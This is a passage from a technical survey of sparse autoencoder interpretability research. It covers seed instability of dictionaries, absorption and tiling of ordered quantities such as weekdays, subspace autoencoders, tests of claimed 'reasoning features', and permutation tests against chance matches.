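Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, then paired the latents of the two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

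Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Agreement fell with dictionary size, rose with longer training, and was higher for autoencoders with the L1 penalty than for top-k ones. Earlier studies that used the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2.

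Latents without a partner were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The most similar latent in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, so a search for a latent that responds to such citations could succeed with one seed and fail with another.

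*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison of 96 top-k dictionaries for GPT-2. On average, a latent from one dictionary reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never, and the first group was larger. Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen to compensate for unstable latents being active less often.

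The directions of the unstable latents occupied a smaller region of activation space than those of the stable latents, and that region was much the same in every dictionary, so the unstable latents were not just noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary did almost as well on another. In a simulation with known directions confined to a small region, the autoencoders found the region but not the individual directions.

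This resembles the sixty-four mixed variables, where the information stays the same but the axes are arbitrary. A quantity in the shared region may be equally decodable with every seed but have its own latent with only some seeds. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones, so spelling latents may be especially unstable.

### Sets of active latents

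Since single latents are unreliable, researchers might look at the whole set of latents active on a word. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether these sets change as expected when a phrase becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should activate latents for the colour and keep those for "shovel" active.

The experiment used 200 series of phrases, each with a noun and up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's original latents, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. For the main model, Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer.

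Absorption could produce this pattern if a latent for yellow shovels replaced the one for shovels. But matryoshka autoencoders, which should have less absorption, lost latents in much the same way as the others. Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption alone doesn't explain the pattern. In most cases where a lost latent had been active earlier, its input at the noun was now close to the threshold rather than strongly negative, so a small change in the activation can switch a latent off.

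These results don't show that the network stops encoding "shovel". The activation at the noun might change because the network no longer needs some of the information there, or the dictionary might describe nearly the same information with different latents. A probe for "shovel" that works equally well with and without the adjective would favour the second explanation.

### Fast encoders and exact sparse inference

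A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes every latent's activity in a single step, which is fast but approximate. A slower alternative is to keep the dictionary fixed and search, for each activation, for the latent activities that best balance reconstruction error against the sparsity penalty. The FISTA algorithm does this by starting from zero and making repeated corrections. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the encoder's single-step approximation explains why sparse autoencoders do badly on new combinations of familiar quantities.

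Researchers simulated activations from known directions in superposition and held out some combinations from the training data. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, a classifier using its output identified a chosen quantity in the held-out combinations with about 97 per cent accuracy, even with 10,000 quantities. Sparse autoencoders did not match that accuracy, even with more training data or when FISTA replaced their encoders, mainly because many of the directions in their dictionaries were wrong.

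The word "short" shows how this can happen. If its activation is s + t and the dictionary contains s and (s + t)/√2, reconstructing the activation exactly from those two columns requires leaving the S latent at zero. Even a better encoder can't make that latent active without making the reconstruction worse.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA while learning the dictionary. In simulations with up to 500 quantities, this method was 92 per cent accurate on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the activations. With thousands of quantities, it failed to learn good directions. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.6 for a linear probe and 94.6 for a top-k autoencoder. The classifiers could use all the latents, so these figures measure what can be decoded from each dictionary, not whether any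 single latent tracks the answer.

### Failures that would hide an encoded quantity

None of these failures changes the network's activations, so a quantity can remain decodable from them regardless of the dictionary. A search for a single latent is most likely to miss the quantity when the dictionary is too small to include it or when the seed produced different axes. Repeating the search with other sizes and seeds guards against both problems. In a narrow dictionary, hedging makes the result harder to interpret, because a latent that mainly tracks something else may weakly match the quantity.

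When a feature is split among several latents, whether the dictionary counts as capturing it depends on the standard used. If two latents each cover half of the positive examples and are never active elsewhere, each has an F1 score of 0.67, although together they identify every example correctly. If five latents share the examples equally, each scores only 0.33. Dictionaries can also divide ordered quantities, such as dates, among many latents. Top-k probes will still find the quantity if k is large enough and the reconstruction has not lost the information.

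Absorption is more likely to hide exceptions to what a latent tracks than to hide the whole quantity. Latent 6510 would pass a search that required an F1 score of 0.8, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it tracks every word starting with S. If the search required 0.9, the latent would fail, and the researcher might report that the dictionary had no latent for S. The researcher could catch either mistake by training a linear probe and checking the words on which the probe and the latent differ.

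## Days of the week, ages and other ordered quantities

A spelling latent usually tracks its letter but fails to activate on particular words. For a quantity with many ordered values, such as a date, an age or a temperature, a dictionary may have no latent that tracks it, even when the activations encode it precisely.

### A circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the dictionaries of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for quantities that need more than one dimension. They grouped latents whose directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the directions in which the result varied most. For one group in GPT-2, the activations on weekday names formed a circle with the days in order. Other groups gave circles for the months and the years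 of the twentieth century.

On such a circle, a weekday has two coordinates,

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

where α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. One coordinate is not enough. Along the direction that points at Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value.

Any two quantities can share a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to distinguish a two-dimensional quantity from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some of the inputs. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, such that either a and b are statistically independent, or the inputs fall into two non-overlapping classes and b is always zero on one of them. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case, and a code with a separate axis for each breed of dog is an example of the second.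 All other features are irreducible.

A full circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing the cosine of an angle narrows its sine to two values, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no class of inputs can lie along a line.

Real activations are noisier, so the researchers measured degrees of reducibility. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and was 0.95 bits for the weekdays. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. It was 0.475 for the weekdays, compared with 2/7, or 0.29, for seven equally common points spaced evenly on a circle. The weekdays therefore fall somewhat short of the ideal, but they still ranked ninth out of 1,000 groups on a score that combined the two indices.

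To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Although GPT-2 has the circles, it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so it cannot do this arithmetic.

The researchers then intervened on the two larger models. They took the five leading principal components of the activations at the day's name and trained a linear probe to map them to the circle. Next, they changed the activation's position on the circle to that of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle,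 Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

This is good evidence that the two coordinates are sufficient. It does not rule out that the models also encode the day elsewhere, because the researchers averaged out the rest of the activation in case it held backup copies.

They also repeated the intervention in Mistral with the plane found by grouping dictionary latents, which needed labels only to locate the days within it. They measured the average difference in logits between the original answer and the new one, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the difference was −2.01 for the dictionary plane and −2.58 for the probe's plane. At layer 6, which neither plane came from, it was −2.32 for the dictionary plane and 0.03 for the probe's, so the dictionary plane transferred much better to a nearby layer.

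### Probes that suit an ordered quantity

An ordinary linear probe for α would do badly on a circle, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours but their numbers are 6 and 0. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe out of sine waves instead. It gives each candidate value r the score

Σ zⱼaⱼ sin(ωⱼr + φⱼ), with z = Wh

and picks the value with the highest score. Training sets the matrix W and the size, frequency and phase of each wave. Since a wave has a height at every r, the probe can score values that never appeared in its training data.

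Štefánik and colleagues trained the probe on six weekdays and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each day in turn. It was right on six of the seven days for all six models they tested, and on 11 of the 12 months. It missed only Monday and January, and when the researchers reversed the order, the misses moved to Sunday and December. They suspect the probe has a blind spot at r = 0. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best held-out results on very few examples. Far more data was available for ordinary numbers in natural text, and there sinusoidal probes were in most cases over 90 per cent accurate on numbers absent from training.

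A researcher who used only TunedLens, a general-purpose method for translating activations into words, would have greatly underestimated what a Llama model with a billion parameters encodes about numbers. When a long number takes up several tokens, the activation at the last token also encodes the earlier ones. The sinusoidal probe recovered the token immediately before the last with 99 per cent accuracy. TunedLens recovered number tokens no more than two steps back, and even then only about half the time.

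### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how a dictionary represents such a quantity. The researchers first collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The activations lay along a line for temperatures and ages, a circle for weekdays and a helix for years. The paper calls these shapes manifolds, a term for smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along one of them smoothly shifted the model's next-token probabilities, for instance from words for cold to words for hot.

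In their definition, a dictionary captures a shape if one small group of latents can rebuild every point on it. More exactly, there has to be a fixed group S, with at most k latents, such that

‖h − Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents in S

for every point h on the shape. Here, k is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the shape. A circle needs only one number to give a position on it, but it lies in a plane, so k = 2.

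Alternatively, a dictionary can tile the shape, with each latent active on only part of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the parts hardly overlap. Moving from Monday to Tuesday on the circle of weekdays would then switch off the latent for Monday and switch on the one for Tuesday. In dilution, the parts overlap heavily, so several latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

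Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions, including that no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, the absolute cosine similarity of any two directions must be below 1/3. Among any three directions in a plane, at least two have such a similarity of 1/2 or more, so the theorem assumes that the dictionary has only two latents in the plane. It doesn't show that training would produce such a dictionary.

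Training has a reason not to. Suppose that n latents have directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The cheapest exact reconstruction of a point uses the two nearest directions, and its average sparsity penalty is

λ(n/π) tan(π/n)

This is 1.27λ for four latents, 1.05λ for eight and 1.01λ for 24. The penalty cannot fall below λ, so extra latents keep reducing the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle and found that each latent became active on one arc. They warn that a dictionary may use latents for finer tiles instead of rarer quantities. A search for a rarer quantity could then fail because the dictionary leaves it out.

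### One latent for each value

When an ordered quantity is shattered, it is easy to calculate how little information a single latent can carry about it. Suppose q takes the values 1 to n with equal probability, and the dictionary has one latent for each value, which is 1 when q has that value and 0 otherwise.

The variance of q is (n² − 1)/12. The most informative latents are those at the two ends of the range. Take the latent for q = 1. It is on with probability 1/n, and the average of q is 1 when it is on and (n + 2)/2 when it is off, a difference of n/2. The variance it explains is therefore

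(1/n)(1 − 1/n)(n/2)² = (n − 1)/4

Dividing by the variance of q gives

R² = 3/(n + 1)

This is 27 per cent for n = 10 and 3 per cent for n = 100. Latents near the middle of the range explain almost nothing individually, but all the latents together explain q completely, because the sum of each latent times its value is exactly q.

Top-k probes improve slowly when n is large. The best k latents are those at the ends of the range, which leave m = n − k consecutive values that the probe cannot tell apart, so

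R² = 1 − m(m² − 1) / (n(n² − 1))

A top-5 probe explains 88 per cent of the variance for n = 10 but only 14 per cent for n = 100. With 100 values, a probe needs 54 latents to explain more than 90 per cent.

Turning q into a yes-or-no question does not help, because the best single latent correctly identifies whether q is in the upper half of a range of 100 values only 51 per cent of the time. Latents with wider tiles do better. One that is on for a tenth of the range can explain 27 per cent of the variance, and one that is on for half of it can explain 75 per cent, which is about the most any on/off latent can explain.

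Each latent in this example still detects its own value perfectly. The dictionary supports a feature-level claim about a particular age, such as 37, but not about age in general.

### From simulated shapes to Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues first simulated activations built from known shapes to see when dictionaries capture them. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together points from four of them. They then trained top-k autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

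Capture was best when about four latents were active. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and with many more, the dictionaries moved into dilution. Even the best setting cannot have fully captured most shapes. Each shape needs one to four latents, 2.6 on average, so capturing four shapes at the same time would usually take about ten active latents.

For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, on 500 million tokens. They analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations. For each quantity, they built up a group of latents one at a time, always adding the one that explained the most of what remained. The reconstruction kept improving well after the group had more latents than the shape has dimensions. By their definition, the dictionaries had diluted these quantities instead of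 capturing them.

The latents most active on weekdays each responded mainly to particular days. With calendar years as inputs, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years. Tokenization may partly explain this. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so a four-digit year takes two tokens, and the second may hold only the last digit. Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, where a latent for the digit 7 would look like one that responds to every tenth year.

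### Finding the groups from co-activation

A researcher with labels can find the latents that tile a quantity by checking which ones respond to its values. Without labels, the main clue is which latents are active together and which ones avoid each other. Bhalla and colleagues recorded each latent as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

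p(s) ∝ exp(Σ cᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of latents. cᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the tie between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. Capture should give mostly positive ties within a group, since its latents are active together. Shattering should give negative ties, and dilution should give a mixture of positive and negative ones. An algorithm then looks for groups with strong ties of either sign.

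In the simulation, the method recovered the groups and the shapes, most clearly when roughly 8 to 16 latents were active. On a dictionary for Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which seemed to track measurement error in scientific writing.

The researchers also compared five measures of how strongly two latents are associated, using nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that the other is, separated the three groups best, while cosine similarity between directions did not separate them. With so few latents, the test is weak evidence of how the measures would rank across a whole dictionary.

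Despite this result for cosine similarity, Engels and colleagues could use it to find their circles because they could link latents in a chain. If seven directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62 and the most distant pairs have a similarity of −0.90. Linking each latent to its neighbours joins the whole circle, even though comparing every pair would make many of them look unrelated.

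Negative ties between rare latents are hard to detect. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in 1,000, they should be active together by chance about once in a million tokens. A sample of a million tokens therefore has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case. Showing that the latents are active together less often than chance predicts would take a much larger sample. Bhalla and colleagues regard the whole method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

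### Autoencoders built from subspaces

Researchers can build the groups into the autoencoder instead of reassembling them afterwards. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, June 2026) proposes such a design, called SASA. It divides the dictionary's directions into groups of, for example, six. On each input, the encoder computes the coordinates of every group, keeps the groups whose coordinates are largest overall, and sets the others to zero. All the coordinates in an active group can vary freely and can be negative. A further penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

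The design follows from a calculation of how many latents tiling requires. If only one ordinary latent can be active at a time, reconstructing every point on a circle to within 10 per cent of the radius takes 32 latents, and getting within 1 per cent takes 315. A SASA group can reconstruct the circle exactly with two coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that the number of latents grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks, unless as many latents can be active at once as the quantity has dimensions. They also prove that under the L1 penalty, a dictionary that already spans a quantity's subspace can lower its loss by adding more directions within that subspace.

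The researchers compared SASA with three other kinds of sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, using the same training data and 24,576 directions for each. One test used ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, months, countries and colours. For each family, they chose the SASA group or up to six ordinary latents that best detected it, then trained a linear classifier on them to predict which member was present. SASA's accuracy was 86.2 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for the best of the others.

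This test measures how compactly a dictionary stores a family, not how much information the whole dictionary holds. If an ordinary dictionary had one on/off latent per month, a classifier using six of them could identify six months but not tell the other six apart. If all months were equally common, it would be right at most 58 per cent of the time, although using all twelve latents would allow perfect accuracy.

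SASA also had drawbacks. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7 per cent of the model's performance on a standard scale, compared with 99.6 or 99.7 per cent for the other methods. Its groups can also cover more than a single concept. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional space.

In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of the activation in a weekday group's subspace. In prompts that called for a weekday, the total probability of a weekday as the next word fell from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent. Removing a random subspace had no effect. Adding the group's steering vector to other prompts raised the probability from 5.0 to as much as 80.1 per cent. These experiments show that the group affects whether the model names a weekday, but they don't test whether it can be used to control which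 weekday it names.

### Which negative results the geometry could explain

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this geometry explains many disappointing findings about sparse autoencoders. For example, dictionaries change from one training run to the next, steering with single latents often fails, and latents are hard to describe automatically. They attribute these findings more to the habit of interpreting latents one at a time than to a failure of the autoencoders.

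Tiling is most useful for explaining why a search for a single latent failed. If a dictionary tiles an ordered quantity, no single latent will track it, and the 3/(n + 1) example shows how complete the failure can be. If tiling is the cause, a larger group of latents should recover the quantity, which researchers can check. A quantity with only two values leaves much less to tile, so a failed search for its latent needs another explanation, unless the quantity really comes in many degrees or kinds.

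The explanation offered for changes between training runs is that the same curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues found that directions matched poorly across dictionaries, while the latents' activity on a given shape matched well. But they compared dictionaries from different kinds of autoencoder, not different seeds. They also point out that any dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so some agreement was to be expected.

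Shifted tiles alone cannot explain the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds. They counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. If two dictionaries each tile a circle with the same number of evenly spaced latents, every latent in one is within half a tile of a latent in the other, so their similarity is at least 0.71 with four latents and 0.90 with seven. Tiling could produce the mismatches only if the dictionaries used different numbers of tiles or tiled higher-dimensional shapes. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding fits the geometric account better, because their unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. However, flat subspaces could produce the same result.

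*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader explanation of why dictionaries disagree. It shows that each kind of sparse autoencoder assumes a particular arrangement of concepts and tends to miss concepts that do not fit. The standard ReLU kind assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others, while the top-k kind assumes that concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. The paper's alternative, SpaDE, makes neither assumption and recovered concepts that the others had missed, but in Bhalla and colleagues' tests it explained only about 62 per cent of the variance in Llama's activations.

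The argument about steering is plausible but largely untested. Increasing one latent moves an activation in a straight line, which takes it off a curved path. Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving along the curve works, but did not compare this with steering by single latents on the same task. Steering has also failed for properties whose representations need not be curved, such as the truth of a statement.

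If anything, ordinary latents are easier to describe automatically than SASA's groups. A latent for Tuesday is easy to describe, even if it covers only a seventh of the circle. When Dalili and Mahdavi asked a language model to describe units and predict where they would be active, its predictions scored 83.2 per cent for SASA's groups and between 86.3 and 88.4 per cent for ordinary latents. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group combining several related values is harder to summarise in one description.

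Absorption does not require a curve either, as the example of the word "short" showed. SASA still reduced it in the first-letter test, where words were fully absorbed 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best of the other autoencoders. Cutting the width of SASA's groups from six directions to two raised a related measure of first-letter absorption only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent, but raised the equivalent figure for the concept families from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent. Extra dimensions therefore seem important for families such as months and countries, but much less so for spelling.

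Tiling spreads information across latents without losing it, so it also does not explain why probes with access to many latents did worse than probes on raw activations in some of the 2025 comparisons discussed later.

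## Reasoning features in language models

Tiling and absorption can hide a quantity that a network encodes. A search can also find a latent that seems to track a quantity but responds to something that usually occurs with it. Several studies have reported "reasoning features", latents that are active when a language model works through a problem step by step, and some found that steering with them made the model reason at greater length. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such latents in six models. None of the latents that went through the full set of tests passed.

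### Selecting latents by contrast

Researchers usually find these latents by contrastive selection. They run the model on two collections of text, one with reasoning and one without, and pick the latents whose activity differs most. Ma and colleagues took their reasoning text from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They used 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each latent's highest activity in each passage. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d,

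d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The average for the top 100 was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

Individually, these latents were still weak detectors. In one set of 100 with an average d of 0.83, the mean AUC was 0.67, so a typical latent activated more strongly on a reasoning passage than on a non-reasoning one only about two times in three.

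The larger problem is that the two collections differ in more than reasoning. Written-out reasoning is full of words such as "Wait", "Let's" and "therefore", so a latent that responds to "Wait" will rank highly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a translation model that must choose a grammatical gender for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active on all of them could track either gender or occupation, and more data of the same kind cannot show which.

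### Adding a few words to ordinary text

To separate reasoning from wording, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each latent and added three of them to passages from the Pile, at the start, spread throughout, or in place of other words. They also tried short phrases, with and without the words that usually come before them. For each latent, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the largest effect from any method.

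The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The added words had at least a small effect (d of 0.2 or more) on 45 to 90 per cent of the latents in each combination. Of the 1,400 selections, 44 per cent showed a large effect, 12 per cent a medium one, 18 per cent a small one and 26 per cent almost none. In two Gemma 2 models, 43 to 56 per cent of latents responded, mostly weakly.

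A small effect is not strong evidence against a latent, because a latent that tracked reasoning might react a little to "let us consider", words that often mean reasoning is about to start. The large effects are stronger evidence against a latent, but their size relative to the activity on real reasoning text also matters. For one combination, Ma and colleagues report that the latents' mean activity was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, with medians of 26, 69 and 144. Adding words therefore closed most of the gap in the mean but well under half of the gap in the median, which suggests that a few very active latents account for much of the change in the mean.

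The small overlap between question types is also evidence that the selected latents don't track reasoning in general. A latent that did should be in the top 100 for both mathematics and general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models, the two lists had only 11 to 32 latents in common at any one layer. Chance would produce an overlap of less than one, so the lists are still related.

### Counterexamples for the remaining latents

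Latents that hardly responded to added words went on to another test. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each combination, 248 in all, and showed the language model Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that activated each one most. Gemini proposed what the latent was detecting and then tried to write two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that raised the latent above half of its highest activity on reasoning text
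- paraphrases of strongly activating passages that kept the meaning but left the latent below 5 per cent of that maximum

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. It classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning latent, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of the 117 latents tested in three further models as genuine reasoning latents.

One latent in the smaller Gemma 3 model was most active on passages such as a child's division problem about sharing 17 sweets. It was also strongly active on alarm clock instructions containing "I need to figure out", but not on a paraphrase of the division problem that said "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind". The latent seems to respond to first-person planning language, whatever the subject.

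Some of the published counterexamples are less convincing. A passage about checking car tyres counts as text without reasoning, although the speaker is working out which tyre looks low. One paraphrase reads as a plain list of uses for machine learning in healthcare, so it may have lost the reasoning along with the wording. The procedure is also very strict. Latent 6510 tracks words starting with S fairly well, but testing it on "short" would produce false negatives. Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on latents whose meaning is undisputed, so we can't compare the score of 0 out of 248 with what good latents would get.

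Ma and colleagues also steered the larger Gemma 3 model with its top three latents, pushing each to twice its highest observed activity. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. The lower two scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's output in general. They also point out that steering is a poor test of whether a latent encodes reasoning. A latent for the word "Wait" could make a model write "Wait" more often and then check its answer, without encoding anything about the checking.

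### How sparsity can keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a dictionary might have a latent for the cue but none for reasoning. Suppose that the activation on reasoning text is

h = av + bg

where v is the direction of a cue, such as "Wait", and is the same every time. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It follows a normal distribution, spread evenly over N other directions, and its average squared length is 1. The dictionary contains exactly the right directions, all perpendicular, so any loss must come from the sparsity penalty.

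With perpendicular directions, minimising the squared error plus λ Σ |fᵢ| has a simple solution. It moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. Let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so that the threshold is 0.1. The cue survives with a value of 0.9. If the varying part covers 100 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.1 in size, and only 15 per cent of its squared length survives. With 400 directions, 1.2 per cent survives, and with 900 it is 0.04 per cent. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives is at most

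2b²φ(u)/u, with u = λ√N / (2b)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This falls exponentially as N grows. They prove a related result for top-k autoencoders.

Absorption requires one quantity to be a special case of another, whereas this effect depends on the number of directions involved and on the assumption that the varying part has no sparse structure of its own. If reasoning consists of recurring steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking an answer, each step could have its own direction, and a dictionary could keep those directions. The theorem does not describe how real models represent reasoning, and Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments.

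### Reasoning may still be represented

In this theoretical model, the activation contains all of bg, and only the dictionary's version of it is missing. The failed latents therefore don't show that the language model fails to represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out information spread over many latents, a nonlinear encoding, or latents that respond to both wording and reasoning.

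A linear probe might also miss it. If the cue is absent, bg averages zero in every direction, so there is no average difference between reasoning and other text for a linear probe to detect. A decoder that sums the squares of the N coordinates would do much better. If N is large, the sum is close to b² on reasoning text, and it is zero on text with no activity in those directions. This is another case where a representation-level claim depends on the class of decoder.

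Ma and colleagues did not train probes on whole activations, so it remains open whether these models encode reasoning at the representation level. A probe that separated mathematics solutions from web pages would not settle this, because it could rely on the same words that activate the latents. The probe would have to identify reasoning correctly in passages where the wording does not indicate whether reasoning is present, like the better counterexamples that Gemini wrote.

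### Chance matches in a large search

A latent that tracks a real difference in wording between the two kinds of text will separate them in fresh samples too. A search through thousands of latents can also produce matches by chance.

Suppose that m latents are independent of one another and of the label, and that their activity is roughly normal. On n examples, the correlation between one latent and the label is then about normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The largest of m such draws is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero, so the best correlation is about

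r = √(2 ln(m) / n)

For m = 16,384 latents and n = 200 examples, the formula gives 0.31. This approximation is slightly high, and the typical maximum is nearer 0.28, but either value could be mistaken for a finding. A single latent chosen in advance would rarely exceed 0.14 by chance. Adding examples lowers the chance maximum much more than shrinking the dictionary does. Increasing the examples to 2,000 lowers the estimate to 0.10, while cutting the dictionary to 2,048 latents only lowers it to 0.28.

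Chance does not explain the reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues found. With their 2,000 passages, the largest correlation expected by chance is about 0.10, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.2, far below the averages of their top 100 latents. Chance is a greater danger in small studies. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes an exploratory search of 16,384 latents for ones that respond to coherent, contradictory or underdetermined statements. The search used the same 85 examples to select the latents and to show how selective they were. Only about 11 latents were active on each prompt, so at most about 930 can have been active at all, but even with that many candidates the largest correlation expected by chance is 0.40. The researcher calls the selected latents candidates, not established detectors, and warns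 that a few surface patterns could explain them.

### Permutation tests and fresh examples

The formula gives a rough idea of the scale of the danger, but it is not a reliable threshold for real latents. Latents are mostly zero, with occasional large values, so the normal approximation can fail badly. Suppose that only 5 of 200 examples have the property, and that a latent is active on a single example. There is a 1 in 40 chance that this example is one of the five, in which case the correlation is 0.44, well above 0.31. Among 1,000 such latents, about 25 would reach 0.44 by luck.

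Real latents also depend on one another. Several latents in a dictionary may respond to nearly the same thing, so there are fewer independent chances for a match than the dictionary's size suggests, and the formula overstates the largest chance match. Dependence among the examples makes the formula understate it. If 200 prompts come from 20 templates, a latent that responds to one template gets ten examples right or wrong together, and the effective value of n is closer to 20.

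A permutation test avoids these assumptions. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the entire search and records the best score. The activations stay the same, so the latents keep their distributions and their dependence on one another in every shuffled search. If 4 of 999 shuffled searches match or beat the best score from the real labels, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

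The repeated search has to include every choice that depended on the labels, such as the layer, the dictionary or the activation threshold. If the examples come in groups, the shuffling has to preserve the group structure. For instance, when all the prompts from one template share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between templates, not between individual prompts.

A permutation test can show that the best-matching latent scores better than chance, but its score is still too high on average, because picking the highest score favours latents that scored well partly by chance. To correct this, the researcher can pick the latent and fix its threshold on one set of examples, then report its score on another. Only one latent is tested on the second set, so with 200 examples the standard deviation of a chance correlation is 0.07, regardless of the dictionary's size.

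Both methods would have accepted a latent for the word "Wait", because it separates the two kinds of text. Catching that mistake requires fresh examples that differ from the old ones in wording, subject or source.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

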